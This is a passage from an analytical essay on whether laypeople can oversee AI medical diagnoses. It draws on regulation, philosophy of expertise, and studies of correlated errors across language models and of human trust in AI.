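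This view is too strong as a general rule, though. Anyone who can rerun a crashing program can test a fix they could not have written, and Collins found the unstated assumption in Barish's argument even though he could not build a detector. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, so his claim best fits diagnoses that have no quick test. His evidence also predates today's language models, and one evaluation he cites counts against his claim, because staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

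### Four conditions, applied to a carrier

Davy van de Sande and colleagues write in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* that human judgment protects patients only if the overseer has knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene.

A patient at home with a chatbot does surprisingly well on three of these. The patient can spend a whole evening on one diagnosis, unless the illness is an emergency. The patient also has the authority to reject the advice, though a care assistant who passes on an AI's diagnosis of a resident may have much less. Patients have some ability to intervene, since they can ignore the advice or go to an emergency department, but they can't order a scan.

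The carrier fails the knowledge condition. The other three conditions determine what an overseer can do with a doubt, but a carrier has no well-founded doubt to act on. A patient who spends the evening rereading the AI's explanation gains no independent grounds for judging the diagnosis.

However, the condition as worded requires knowledge of the system, and a layperson could learn how often a chatbot is wrong, and on what kinds of case, without learning any medicine. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes the condition more broadly as "epistemic capacity", which a carrier would find harder to meet.

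Doctors often have enough knowledge to evaluate a diagnosis but too little time. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* in June 2026 that human oversight of medical AI offers more symbolic reassurance than protection. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) reproduces their summary, which gives three reasons. Clinicians work under constraints that keep them from properly questioning an algorithm's output. AI can also amplify existing inequities on a larger scale than any earlier tool could. And a single reviewer, presumed neutral under the rules, will miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups.

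The last reason applies to every overseer who sees one case at a time. Suppose an AI misses heart disease more often in older women from one ethnic minority. Each missed diagnosis might look reasonable, and only a count across many patients would reveal the pattern. A cardiologist might not notice it, and a patient who sees only their own case couldn't.

Abulibdeh and colleagues want clinicians to treat AI as one input to their deliberations, and liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. They also want communities to have the authority to suspend harmful systems. That would give laypeople real power over whether a system runs, but this is a different task from checking its diagnoses.

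### How a nominal overseer can do harm

The argument so far is that a person who only passes a diagnosis along adds no safety. Some sceptics go further and argue that an overseer who can't catch errors makes things worse.

A person who cannot evaluate a diagnosis can still make other people trust the system. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* imagines two hospitals that use the same AI, DocBot, to plan treatments, but only one has doctors review the plans. Studies show that people are more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, and some of the reasons apply even if the human's role is symbolic. Patients may assume that the doctor can explain the plan and could have changed it. If neither is true, they trust DocBot more but are no safer. Someone who relays an AI's diagnosis to a relative could have the same effect on a small scale. When a woman tells her father that his chest pain is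 probably muscular, as the AI told her, he may take it as her own judgment and not ask where it came from. But the studies measure how willing people are to accept AI, not how many come to harm as a result.

A nominal overseer can also take the place of a better safeguard. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to consult it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. Green argues that the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough to use at all, because there was little evidence that a judge's oversight would fix an unreliable tool. Green bases this argument on cases and the wording of policies, and doesn't measure how often agencies would otherwise have adopted a better safeguard.

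The overseer may also be blamed when something goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that here the human takes the blame and the technology's reputation is protected. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred its level from a different tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they were acting on wrong information from a control room that other people had designed. The overseer of an AI diagnosis likewise sees the case mainly through what the AI displays.

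Elish writes about blame, not error rates, but blame can affect safety. A company that can blame a careless user has less reason to fix its product. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, even though, as Green notes, he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Blame can also discourage objections. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst when an AI flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the AI's answer could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but overruling it means extra paperwork, and liability if the AI turns out to be right.

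Overseers don't always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign of the fault, and that investigators had already traced it by the time the story broke. A carrier can't see an AI's mistake either, but has usually read an explanation, so people can easily say afterwards that the carrier should have questioned it. In its reply to Scott Winters's lawsuit, OpenAI put some of the responsibility on the user. Whether that is fair depends largely on what a person in his position could have known.

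### Put an expert in charge, or take the human out

Sceptics agree that a person who cannot evaluate a diagnosis shouldn't be the safeguard, but some want an expert to oversee the AI, while others want no human check where the AI performs better without one.

One experiment supports both sides. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, recruited 48 participants, of whom 30 were doctors and 18 were final-year medical students. The participants listened to recordings of heartbeats and classified them as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, but then made it fail more and more often:

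| Recordings | AI's accuracy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | Participants were right 81% of the time, less often than the AI |
| 11–30 | 60%, then 50% | Participants did better than the AI, but worse than those who judged first had done before seeing its advice |
| 31–40 | 0% | Participants were right 58% of the time |

The results from the last ten recordings support using an expert overseer. The AI was wrong on all ten, so the participants must have rejected 58% of its wrong answers. An overseer who always deferred to the AI would have got every recording wrong, just as the AI did. AI systems do fail unexpectedly, because of a faulty update or a new kind of patient, and then someone with independent grounds for doubt may be the only protection left.

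Even so, the participants were an unreliable safeguard. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable, so most would not have reported the problem. Half of them classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer, which should have protected their independence, but they did worse than the others on the last ten recordings (52% against 65%). Most participants were not heart specialists, and they had only a recording, without a patient to examine. Results from practice are also mixed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that reviewers found actively harmful advice from a language model in 115 of 1,469 visits to Kenyan clinics. The clinicians' final notes contained 67 of those recommendations, so the clinicians left out fewer than half.

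Even if experts perform well, requiring them to check every AI diagnosis would exclude people without access to specialists, who stand to gain most from medical AI. In an interview with Michigan Law, the law professor Nicholson Price says that a tool that can do an ophthalmologist's work loses its value if an ophthalmologist has to check every answer. Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly warn that in poorer countries, where clinicians have huge patient loads, a system that depends on someone always being available to check may increase the risk.

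The case for removing the human starts with the first ten recordings, where accepting every AI answer would have given 90% accuracy and human judgment reduced it to 81%. The AI got one of the ten wrong. Participants must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its right answers, depending on how often they caught the wrong one. Even if they had caught it every time, they would have been only about five times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. With an AI this accurate, a person who reverses yes-or-no answers improves accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

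Other results support this view. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform people assisted by the same AI. In-Mind's review of the research finds that when an AI is better than human experts, involving a human tends to make its decisions less accurate. As AI improves, it will be better than experts at more diagnoses.

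Yet the same essay concedes that these tasks, like licensing exams, isolate reasoning from the rest of clinical practice. Removing the person who checks each case makes it more important that someone checks the system as a whole. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to notice when an AI starts to fail, because they can track its results across many patients. Green's position is similar. He would let algorithms make some decisions largely or entirely alone, if the algorithms have passed rigorous tests and the decision needs little individual discretion. But he rejects simply dropping human oversight. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he wants the agency to justify the choice in writing, produce evidence that any human check works, and win public approval.

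The better conclusion depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the available expert, and on whether anyone is monitoring it. If the AI is clearly more accurate and its results are constantly reviewed, checking each case will probably do more harm than good. An expert is more useful where the AI is new, untested on the patients in question or liable to fail unnoticed.

Under either conclusion, a patient at home still has to describe the symptoms and decide whether to act on the AI's answer. For that patient, putting an expert in charge means seeing a doctor before acting, and removing the human check means following the AI's advice. Both kinds of sceptic would tell the patient not to rely on their own attempt to check the diagnosis.

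### What the law requires of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act supports the view that a competent person should be in charge. Article 14 requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that covers many medical uses. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* explains that Article 26(2) requires whoever deploys such a system, typically the hospital, to assign oversight to a person with the necessary competence, training and authority. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, adds that this person must be able to adapt the system or switch it off.

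These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The AI Act leaves open how much competence overseers need. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* uses the example of software that reads prostate scans. It says overseers must understand both the AI and how clinicians use the scans, and should send a case to a radiologist if the image is poor or the output doesn't seem to match it. They might not need to be radiologists themselves, but on this reading a hospital could not meet its duty by giving the job to an untrained receptionist. The rule does little for a patient who asks a chatbot at home, because the Act doesn't count personal,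 non-professional users as deployers and so doesn't require anyone competent to oversee the conversation.

In the United States, the question of who can oversee software comes up when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the software is a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. Among other conditions, the software must let professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. To meet this condition, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) recommends a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, the data behind it and its results in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected patient information. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because the professional probably won't have time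 for such a review.

Like the sceptics, the test requires an overseer to have their own grounds for judging a diagnosis. But it concerns what the software makes possible, and people may not use the information they get. The participants in the heartbeat experiment knew what data the AI had learned from and how accurate it had been. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the 96% accuracy figure led some of them to doubt themselves instead of the AI. The FDA also defines a professional by licence, not specialty, so dentists and speech-language pathologists count, although the software's explanation has to suit its intended users.

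Patients and caregivers can't fill this role. Software that gives them recommendations about a disease counts as a device, even if it clearly explains the reasons for each recommendation. The FDA therefore doesn't accept a layperson's review as a reason to exempt a product from regulation, though it chooses not to enforce the device rules for some lower-risk software. But whether software counts as a device depends on what its maker intends it for, and the maker of a general chatbot can say that it isn't intended for diagnosis. Toro-Tobon notes that the generative AI used in primary care is often of this general, unregulated kind. A person who consults it may be using a product that no regulator has checked, without a professional to check the answer.

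### The reply that oversight is more than catching errors

The main reply to the sceptics is that oversight involves more than catching errors. Price says that hospitals should decide what they want the human to do, because explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different task from checking that it is right. In-Mind criticises the AI Act for concentrating on reducing risk, where there is little evidence that human oversight works, and neglecting other things a human can provide, such as a way to challenge a decision. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* argues that patients should be able to question an AI-based recommendation and have a human review it. Patients could use that right without knowing whether the diagnosis was correct.

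A sceptic can argue that kindness and a right of appeal, though good to have, make diagnoses safer only if they improve some outcomes. A patient who appeals at random is no more likely to challenge a wrong diagnosis than a correct one. But a person who cannot evaluate a diagnosis can still make it safer by supplying new information, such as telling the AI about a swollen leg that nobody had mentioned.

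Sceptics have more trouble with the objection that grounds for doubting a diagnosis don't have to be medical. The grounds do have to be independent of the AI's reasoning, but a chatbot's poor record on similar cases would be enough.

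## The view that laypeople can judge the source instead of the diagnosis

A patient who knows that a chatbot often misjudges chest pain has a reason to doubt its next answer about chest pain, even without knowing what a clot does to the lungs. This is second-order evidence, which concerns the reliability of a source rather than the truth of a particular claim. Philosophers have asked how much someone who knows nothing about a subject can learn from such evidence. They were considering human experts, and the best-known proposals are older than today's chatbots.

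Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes the problem that much of this work starts from. A novice hears two experts contradict each other and has to decide which one to believe, without time to become an expert. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that trust in experts is blind, because a layperson does not have the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that the layperson may still have reasons to think that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. Similarly, a juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether each eyewitness was there and has good eyesight.

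Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might have: the arguments the experts offer, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

Most overseers of AI have one diagnosis in front of them and no rival expert, and they need more specific evidence than Goldman's novice does. To add safety, an overseer has to object more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right, and general evidence about the AI does not make that possible. Someone who knows only that an AI is right 95% of the time has the same reason to accept each of its diagnoses, and if the figure were 40%, they would have the same reason to reject each one. Either way, they would object equally often to correct and incorrect diagnoses. General evidence can help people choose an AI or decide to see a doctor instead, but identifying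 an AI's mistakes takes evidence that differs from one diagnosis to the next.

### Arguments and fluency

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if outsiders cannot tell whether it is true. The main steps of an expert's argument are usually esoteric, so following the argument seldom gives a novice good grounds for believing the conclusion.

A debate can indirectly show a novice which of two experts knows more. If one has an answer to every point and the other never does, the novice may still infer that the first knows more without being able to assess any of the answers. Goldman treats the speed and smoothness of the answers as a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic and expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert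 every time, unless the expert is also good at debating.

Fluency is an even less reliable guide with AI, because a language model can write right and wrong answers equally fluently, as Collins found when he asked ChatGPT about his books. Fluency may be a sign that a model has absorbed a lot of medical text, but it does not help an overseer pick out the wrong diagnoses.

Exoteric statements, which laypeople can check for themselves, are more useful. A patient may not know whether a strained muscle can make the groin tender, but does know whether the pain came on suddenly or over a week. If the AI's explanation gets that wrong, the patient has a reason to doubt this particular diagnosis. However, patients can only check the explanation against their own account, and the diagnosis can still be wrong even if the explanation gets every detail of that account right.

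### Credentials and interests

Goldman regards credentials as a form of agreement among experts. Universities and licensing bodies certify people they judge to have mastered the field's methods and basic facts. The closest equivalents for an AI are exam results and regulatory clearance. Passing an exam is weaker evidence of competence for an AI than for a doctor, who has usually also examined patients under supervision. Clearance is stronger evidence, but general chatbots often lack it. Both apply to the AI as a whole, so a layperson can't use them to tell which of its diagnoses to doubt.

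Outsiders can often find evidence of bias more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This is a reason to ask who measured an AI model's accuracy. A company that sells a chatbot has an interest in publicising the tests on which the chatbot does well. A patient who knows this should discount the company's figures somewhat, but still has no evidence about whether a particular diagnosis is correct.

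### Track records and benchmark scores

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can sometimes check whether an expert was right without having the expert's knowledge, because a statement that is esoteric at one time can be exoteric at another. Ordinary people cannot work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. Similarly, people who had no idea what was wrong with an air conditioner can see that it runs again after the technician's visit.

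A crashing program fits this description well, but illness often doesn't, because many patients never get a firm diagnosis. Levy adds that a successful repair does not prove it was necessary. If new brake pads work, the mechanic can evidently fit brake pads, but the old pads may have been fine. Likewise, a patient who recovers after taking antibiotics has not learned whether the infection was bacterial.

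A single person also sees too few cases to judge how reliable an AI is. Someone who managed to check 20 diagnoses from an AI that is right 90% of the time would have about a one-in-eight chance of finding no mistakes.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, test a model on far more cases than one person would ever see. But a benchmark score is an average, and a patient's case may differ greatly from the average one. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small language model answer each of a set of medical exam questions eight times. When all eight answers agreed, they were wrong 13.4% of the time on a widely used set of questions and 79% of the time on an expert-level set. A patient who knows both figures still has to work out which set their own case resembles, and that depends partly on the illness they are trying to identify. Exam questions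 also come with the relevant findings already selected, whereas a patient at home may not think to mention a swollen leg.

A track record is more helpful if it is broken down into kinds of case that a layperson can recognise. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 cases are children's rashes, and that an AI is right about 70% of the rashes and 97% of everything else. An overseer sends every rash to an expert who is right 90% of the time. The expert then reviews 30 of the AI's 57 wrong diagnoses and only 70 of its 943 right ones, so the overseer is about seven times as likely to question a wrong diagnosis as a right one. Accuracy rises from 94.3% to 96.3%. The overseer needs no medical knowledge, but must be able to recognise a rash and have good reason to trust the published figures. A category such as "rare diseases" would not help, because nobody knows that a case belongs to it until they have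 the diagnosis.

Track records can also go out of date. Goldman says novices can extend their trust from experts with proven records to the people those experts have trained. Extending trust from one version of an AI to the next is riskier, because an update can introduce new faults.

### When agreement adds nothing

A patient who is unsure about a chatbot's diagnosis can ask a second chatbot, and will probably feel reassured if it gives the same diagnosis. Goldman's example of a guru and his followers helps show whether that reassurance is justified. The followers believe whatever the guru believes, so each is exactly as reliable as he is. But someone who has already heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more from hearing it from a thousand followers.

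Goldman proves this with Bayes' rule, on which evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that the evidence is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Let H be the hypothesis that a diagnosis is right. Let X mean that the first source gives this diagnosis, and Y that the second source gives it too. The strength of the combined evidence is the ratio

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H)

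which is equal to

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] · [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first factor measures how strongly the first source's opinion alone supports the diagnosis, and the second measures how much the second source's agreement adds. A blind follower agrees with the first source whether it is right or wrong, so both probabilities in the second factor are 1, the factor is 1, and the agreement adds nothing. The same is true of a second source that agrees 80% of the time whether the first is right or wrong. Agreement adds support only if the second source is more likely to agree with a correct diagnosis than with a mistaken one. That can happen if it reached its view independently, or if it examined the first source's reasons critically and would have rejected bad ones.

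John Pollock, another philosopher, suggested to Goldman that novices may treat experts as independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field have very often learned from the same third person.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general, that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples are unconvincing. He also gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers. A follower's agreement can matter in some cases. Suppose a doctor accepts everything a certain chatbot suggests about skin conditions because she tested six chatbots and this was the best. Her agreement about today's rash adds nothing for a patient who already knows how accurate the chatbot is. But most patients don't know, and the doctor's reliance on the chatbot gives them a good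 reason to think better of it. The equation still holds here, but the assumption that a follower is equally likely to go along with truths and with mistakes fails, because careful people tend to follow sources that are usually right.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

The value of a second chatbot therefore depends on how often it repeats the first one's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even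 when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Two studies also found that AI models tend to be wrong on the same questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used leading models as judges to pick the better of two answers. The errors of models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The correlation among models in Google's Gemini family was about the same (0.40), so using different companies' models made the errors hardly any more independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, which would almost never have happened if their errors had been independent.

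Taking a majority vote among several models does not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a legal question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

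Some questions have a wrong answer so plausible that even unrelated models would give it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this across 38 models and ten benchmarks and still found more shared errors than chance would produce. Using file compression to detect common patterns in the models' writing, it found that the excess was about half as large among the pairs that wrote most differently as among the pairs that wrote most alike. This finding could help a developer choose a second model. The correction matters little to a patient, though, because a diagnosis that two chatbots both get wrong is equally wrong whether the same symptom misled them or they had learned the same mistake.

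There is less evidence about diagnosis itself. *The Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skeletal Dysplasias in Pediatric Patients* reports that ChatGPT and DeepSeek rarely disagreed about children with disorders of bone growth, probably because they were trained on overlapping medical texts. When they did disagree, neither was consistently better, so a layperson could not resolve the disagreement by always trusting the same model. *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) gives more support for relying on agreement between models. When two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 3, gave the same diagnosis, it was right 91.3% of the time on one dataset and 77.6% on another.

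Some of these figures can be combined to estimate roughly how much a second AI helps. Suppose two AIs are each right 90% of the time and, when both are wrong, give the same wrong diagnosis 60% of the time. The user accepts any diagnosis the AIs agree on and otherwise goes to an expert who is right 90% of the time.

| | Errors independent | Errors correlated at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Second AI repeats a right diagnosis | 90% | 94% |
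| Second AI repeats a wrong diagnosis | 6% | 28% |
| Chance that a diagnosis both give is wrong | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| Final accuracy | 97.6% | 96.0% |

The correlation makes a shared diagnosis more than four times as likely to be wrong as it would be if the errors were independent, so a user who takes agreement as near-proof is making a serious mistake. The second AI still adds useful information. The user in this example raises accuracy from 90% to 96% without any medical knowledge, by seeing an expert when the two AIs disagree. However, the correlation comes from a different task, and errors on difficult diagnoses may overlap more. The expert may also misdiagnose some of the cases that the AIs get wrong.

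Asking the same AI again is much less informative. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people each had language models answer a set of questions 50 times. The most common answer from GPT-4.1, which is no longer a leading model, was wrong on 52% of the hard science questions. Where at least 80% of its answers agreed, it was still wrong on 48%. A smaller model in the same family was wrong on 48% overall and 36% where its answers agreed, so its consistency was a somewhat better guide to whether it was right.

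Two models can also explain the same diagnosis differently without having reached it independently. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared six models on clinical decisions. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but the medical concepts they cited overlapped by only about 9%. The models may have reasoned separately to the same conclusion, or they may have learned the answer from similar texts and attached different reasons to it. A layperson who reads the explanations cannot tell which happened and might assume the first.

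A person is likely to be a more independent second source than another AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that individual physicians named the right diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases where a language model missed it.

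### What an ordinary citizen can check

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, has more confidence in laypeople than Goldman does. She writes about democracies, where citizens vote on policies that depend on science they cannot assess. She argues that these citizens can still judge which scientists are trustworthy and whether those scientists agree. She claims that this is easy in the case of global warming for anyone with an ordinary education and web access.

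Clark's *How Can We Assess Whether to Trust Collectives of Scientists?* summarises Anderson's criteria for trusting scientists as expertise, honesty, epistemic responsibility and consensus. Expertise ranges from a first degree through a doctorate to active research and major prizes. Honest scientists do not select convenient data or misrepresent their opponents, and responsible ones submit their work to review and respond to criticism. In one of Anderson's examples, someone who rejects evolution claims that there are no fossils of transitional species. A palaeontologist lists a series that leads from four-legged animals to whales, and the other person repeats the claim. A listener who has never heard of these fossils can see that repeating the claim does not answer the palaeontologist.

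A patient can try the same thing with a chatbot, for example by asking how the diagnosis explains a swollen leg. If the reply repeats the diagnosis and ignores the leg, the patient has a good reason to doubt this particular diagnosis. However, the test is easy to pass, because a language model can nearly always produce something that sounds like an answer.

Expert consensus is harder to apply to a patient than to the climate, because scientific academies publish statements on global warming but nobody publishes one on whether a particular man's dizziness comes from a clot. A patient can still look up the general advice behind the AI's answer. Someone in Scott Winters's position could check whether health services advise people with dizzy spells to stay at home and move little, and whether they warn of any danger in lying still. This doesn't require judging the diagnosis, but the patient has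 to think of checking.

Applying Anderson's other criteria can take more than an ordinary education. Clark points out that people cannot tell that a scientist is misrepresenting colleagues unless they already know what those colleagues think, and that spotting selective use of data takes extensive research. Most people also lack the time, and spending an evening researching the source could be dangerous if the patient may have a clot in the lung.

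### How laypeople's trust responds to errors

Even if the cues are available, people may not use them well. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested how laypeople respond to one of the clearest cues, a visible mistake. They asked 166 people to imagine being a patient while watching a simulated ultrasound scan for blood clots in the leg. The technician made either two errors or none. In one version he checked his work against a reference book, in another he asked an AI to check it, and in a third the AI monitored him automatically. Every error was corrected, and the final scan was always satisfactory.

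The researchers analysed the results together with those of an earlier experiment on academic advising, with 157 participants. Errors by the human expert lowered all eight ratings of that expert, including expertise, integrity and willingness to use the person again, but did not significantly affect trust in the AI or in the human and AI as a team. This is reasonable, because the expert had made the mistakes and the AI had not. Participants rated the technician lower for needing correction even though the final result was good.

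Trust also depended on how the work was organised. In the medical experiment, participants rated the technician as more expert when an AI monitored him automatically than when he asked for its help or used the book. His own performance did not differ between these conditions, so participants seem to have credited him with some of the reliability of the setup he worked in.

The AI in the experiment never made a mistake, so the results do not show whether people would lower their trust in an AI that did. The participants were also told about each error, but people overseeing AI diagnoses usually are not. In the heartbeat experiment, few participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. The accuracy figure they saw beforehand was the kind of track record that Goldman recommends, and it became misleading once the AI began to fail.

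### The case for abandoning the novice's problem

Levy argues that novices lack the expertise to use Goldman's five kinds of evidence well, though he does not dispute that the evidence is relevant or that people use it. His best example is independence. Scientists constantly rely on one another's results, and most of this dependence is healthy. A biologist, for instance, accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust. A person has to know how a field works to tell whether its experts depend on each other too much. Climate sceptics exploit laypeople's inability to tell by dismissing the scientific consensus as groupthink.

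He thinks the other kinds of evidence have similar weaknesses. Sceptics accuse climate scientists of having financial interests too, and a novice will struggle to compare the two sides' interests. Credentials seldom settle a lasting dispute, because both sides can produce people with excellent ones. A good track record would settle it, but if either side had one, the dispute would already be over.

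Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when an expert in one field passes judgment on a question in another. Such judgments are usually unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who tries to decide between experts is doing the same thing with even less preparation. He thinks people who choose well do so because they already trust good institutions, such as universities and scientific academies, and so trust the people and claims those institutions endorse. People who start by trusting bad sources can apply the same criteria for choosing between experts just as carefully and end up with false beliefs.

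Levy's argument applies only partly to AI diagnosis. He is mainly concerned with public disputes that persist, often because a dishonest side works to keep them going. The accuracy of a diagnostic AI is easier to settle, since a hospital can compare its answers with the diagnoses that scans and biopsies later confirm. But he is right that a patient cannot do this alone. A patient also cannot tell alone whether different AIs make their errors independently. Researchers discovered how far models share errors by comparing their answers to thousands of questions, and one user could not have found this out, however carefully they read the answers. A patient who relies on such findings is trusting the people who published them.

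### Letting institutions do the vetting

Levy concludes that changing the signals people receive would be more useful than teaching them to choose between experts. He compares this to the growth of trade among strangers. When buyers could no longer rely on knowing a seller personally, governments and traders developed other safeguards, including trade associations and stock exchanges. He wants similar safeguards for information, so that the sources people are inclined to trust are reliable. He admits that this will be hard to do without giving governments or companies too much power.

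A regulator or hospital could test diagnostic AI systems and approve the good ones. This would help many people who now choose a chatbot without guidance. But an approved AI would still make mistakes, and approval alone would not help users recognise them. To help with that, the institution would have to publish the AI's accuracy for kinds of case that laypeople can identify, as in the example of the rashes, and update the figures as the AI changes.

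Developers can also build the warning into the AI, so that users don't have to weigh the evidence. Wang and colleagues designed a system that withholds an answer when it looks unreliable. The model answers each question eight times. If the answers are unanimous, the system checks whether the reasons behind them support one another, then searches for evidence against the answer and has the model reconsider. When challenged this way, the model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers, depending on the test, and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. On the widely used exam questions, the system answered more than half of those with unanimous answers. It got 9.0% of these wrong, compared with 13.4% when the model answered all the unanimous questions.

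An operator can set a maximum error rate, and the method provides a statistical guarantee of staying below it. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble those used to set up the system, so a hospital would have to keep checking that they do. When the system declined to give a diagnosis, it would advise the user to consult a clinician.

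## The view that oversight consists of several tasks, some open to laypeople

When a chatbot withholds a doubtful diagnosis and recommends a clinician, the patient still has to make the appointment, describe the symptoms accurately and make sure that any test the clinician orders takes place. None of these tasks requires judging a diagnosis, but the referral may do no good if the patient fails at any of them. Some people conclude that the question of whether laypeople can oversee AI diagnoses is too vague, and would instead ask what tasks oversight involves and what a person needs to know for each.

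### What the human is there to do

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price complain that lawmakers often require a human to take part in an algorithm's decision without specifying what the human should do. They list nine roles the person could play, only some of which concern safety.

A person in a corrective role may fix an ordinary mistake, counteract a bias, or adapt a generally sound answer to one individual. No one did this at Michigan's unemployment agency when its software accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93%. When a human reviewed the accusations, the error rate was much lower, but still 44%.

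Laypeople may be well placed to adapt an answer to an individual. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion if necessary. That assumption is false for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. In the example, a doctor adjusts the estimate, but the doctor has to learn about the refusal from the patient.

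Resilience roles, in which the person takes over or shuts the system down when it malfunctions, also concern safety. A pilot has this role when the autopilot sends a plane into a nosedive. Two other roles can affect safety indirectly. In a friction role, the person slows down a process that could otherwise do harm quickly. In an interface role, the person passes information between the AI and its user, for example by turning a patient's vague description into medical terms. If the resulting description is wrong, the diagnosis may be too.

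The remaining five roles are to give reasons for a decision, respect the dignity of the people it affects, take responsibility for it, show that somebody has acted on the risks of automation, and preserve a human job. These purposes can conflict with safety. Crootof and colleagues point out that saving doctors' jobs does not justify keeping them involved if they injure more patients as a result.

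A person's role determines what powers they need. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, whereas someone who explains a decision must understand it but doesn't need to be able to change it.

### Nine tasks and the expertise they need

The safety-related roles in overseeing a diagnosis involve at least nine tasks. The table uses Collins and Evans's kinds of expertise, but they did not write the list of tasks.

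| Task | Expertise needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that the facts given to the AI are true and complete | Experience of one's own case | Patients know when the pain began and which pills they take, though not always which facts matter |
| Noticing listed alarm signs | None | Experts have already decided which signs are dangerous |
| Checking that the AI suits the case | None, if the maker describes the cases it tested in plain words | The task is to compare that description with the patient |
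| Judging whether the signs support the diagnosis | Contested: interactional or contributory | It depends on knowing what the disease does and does not cause |
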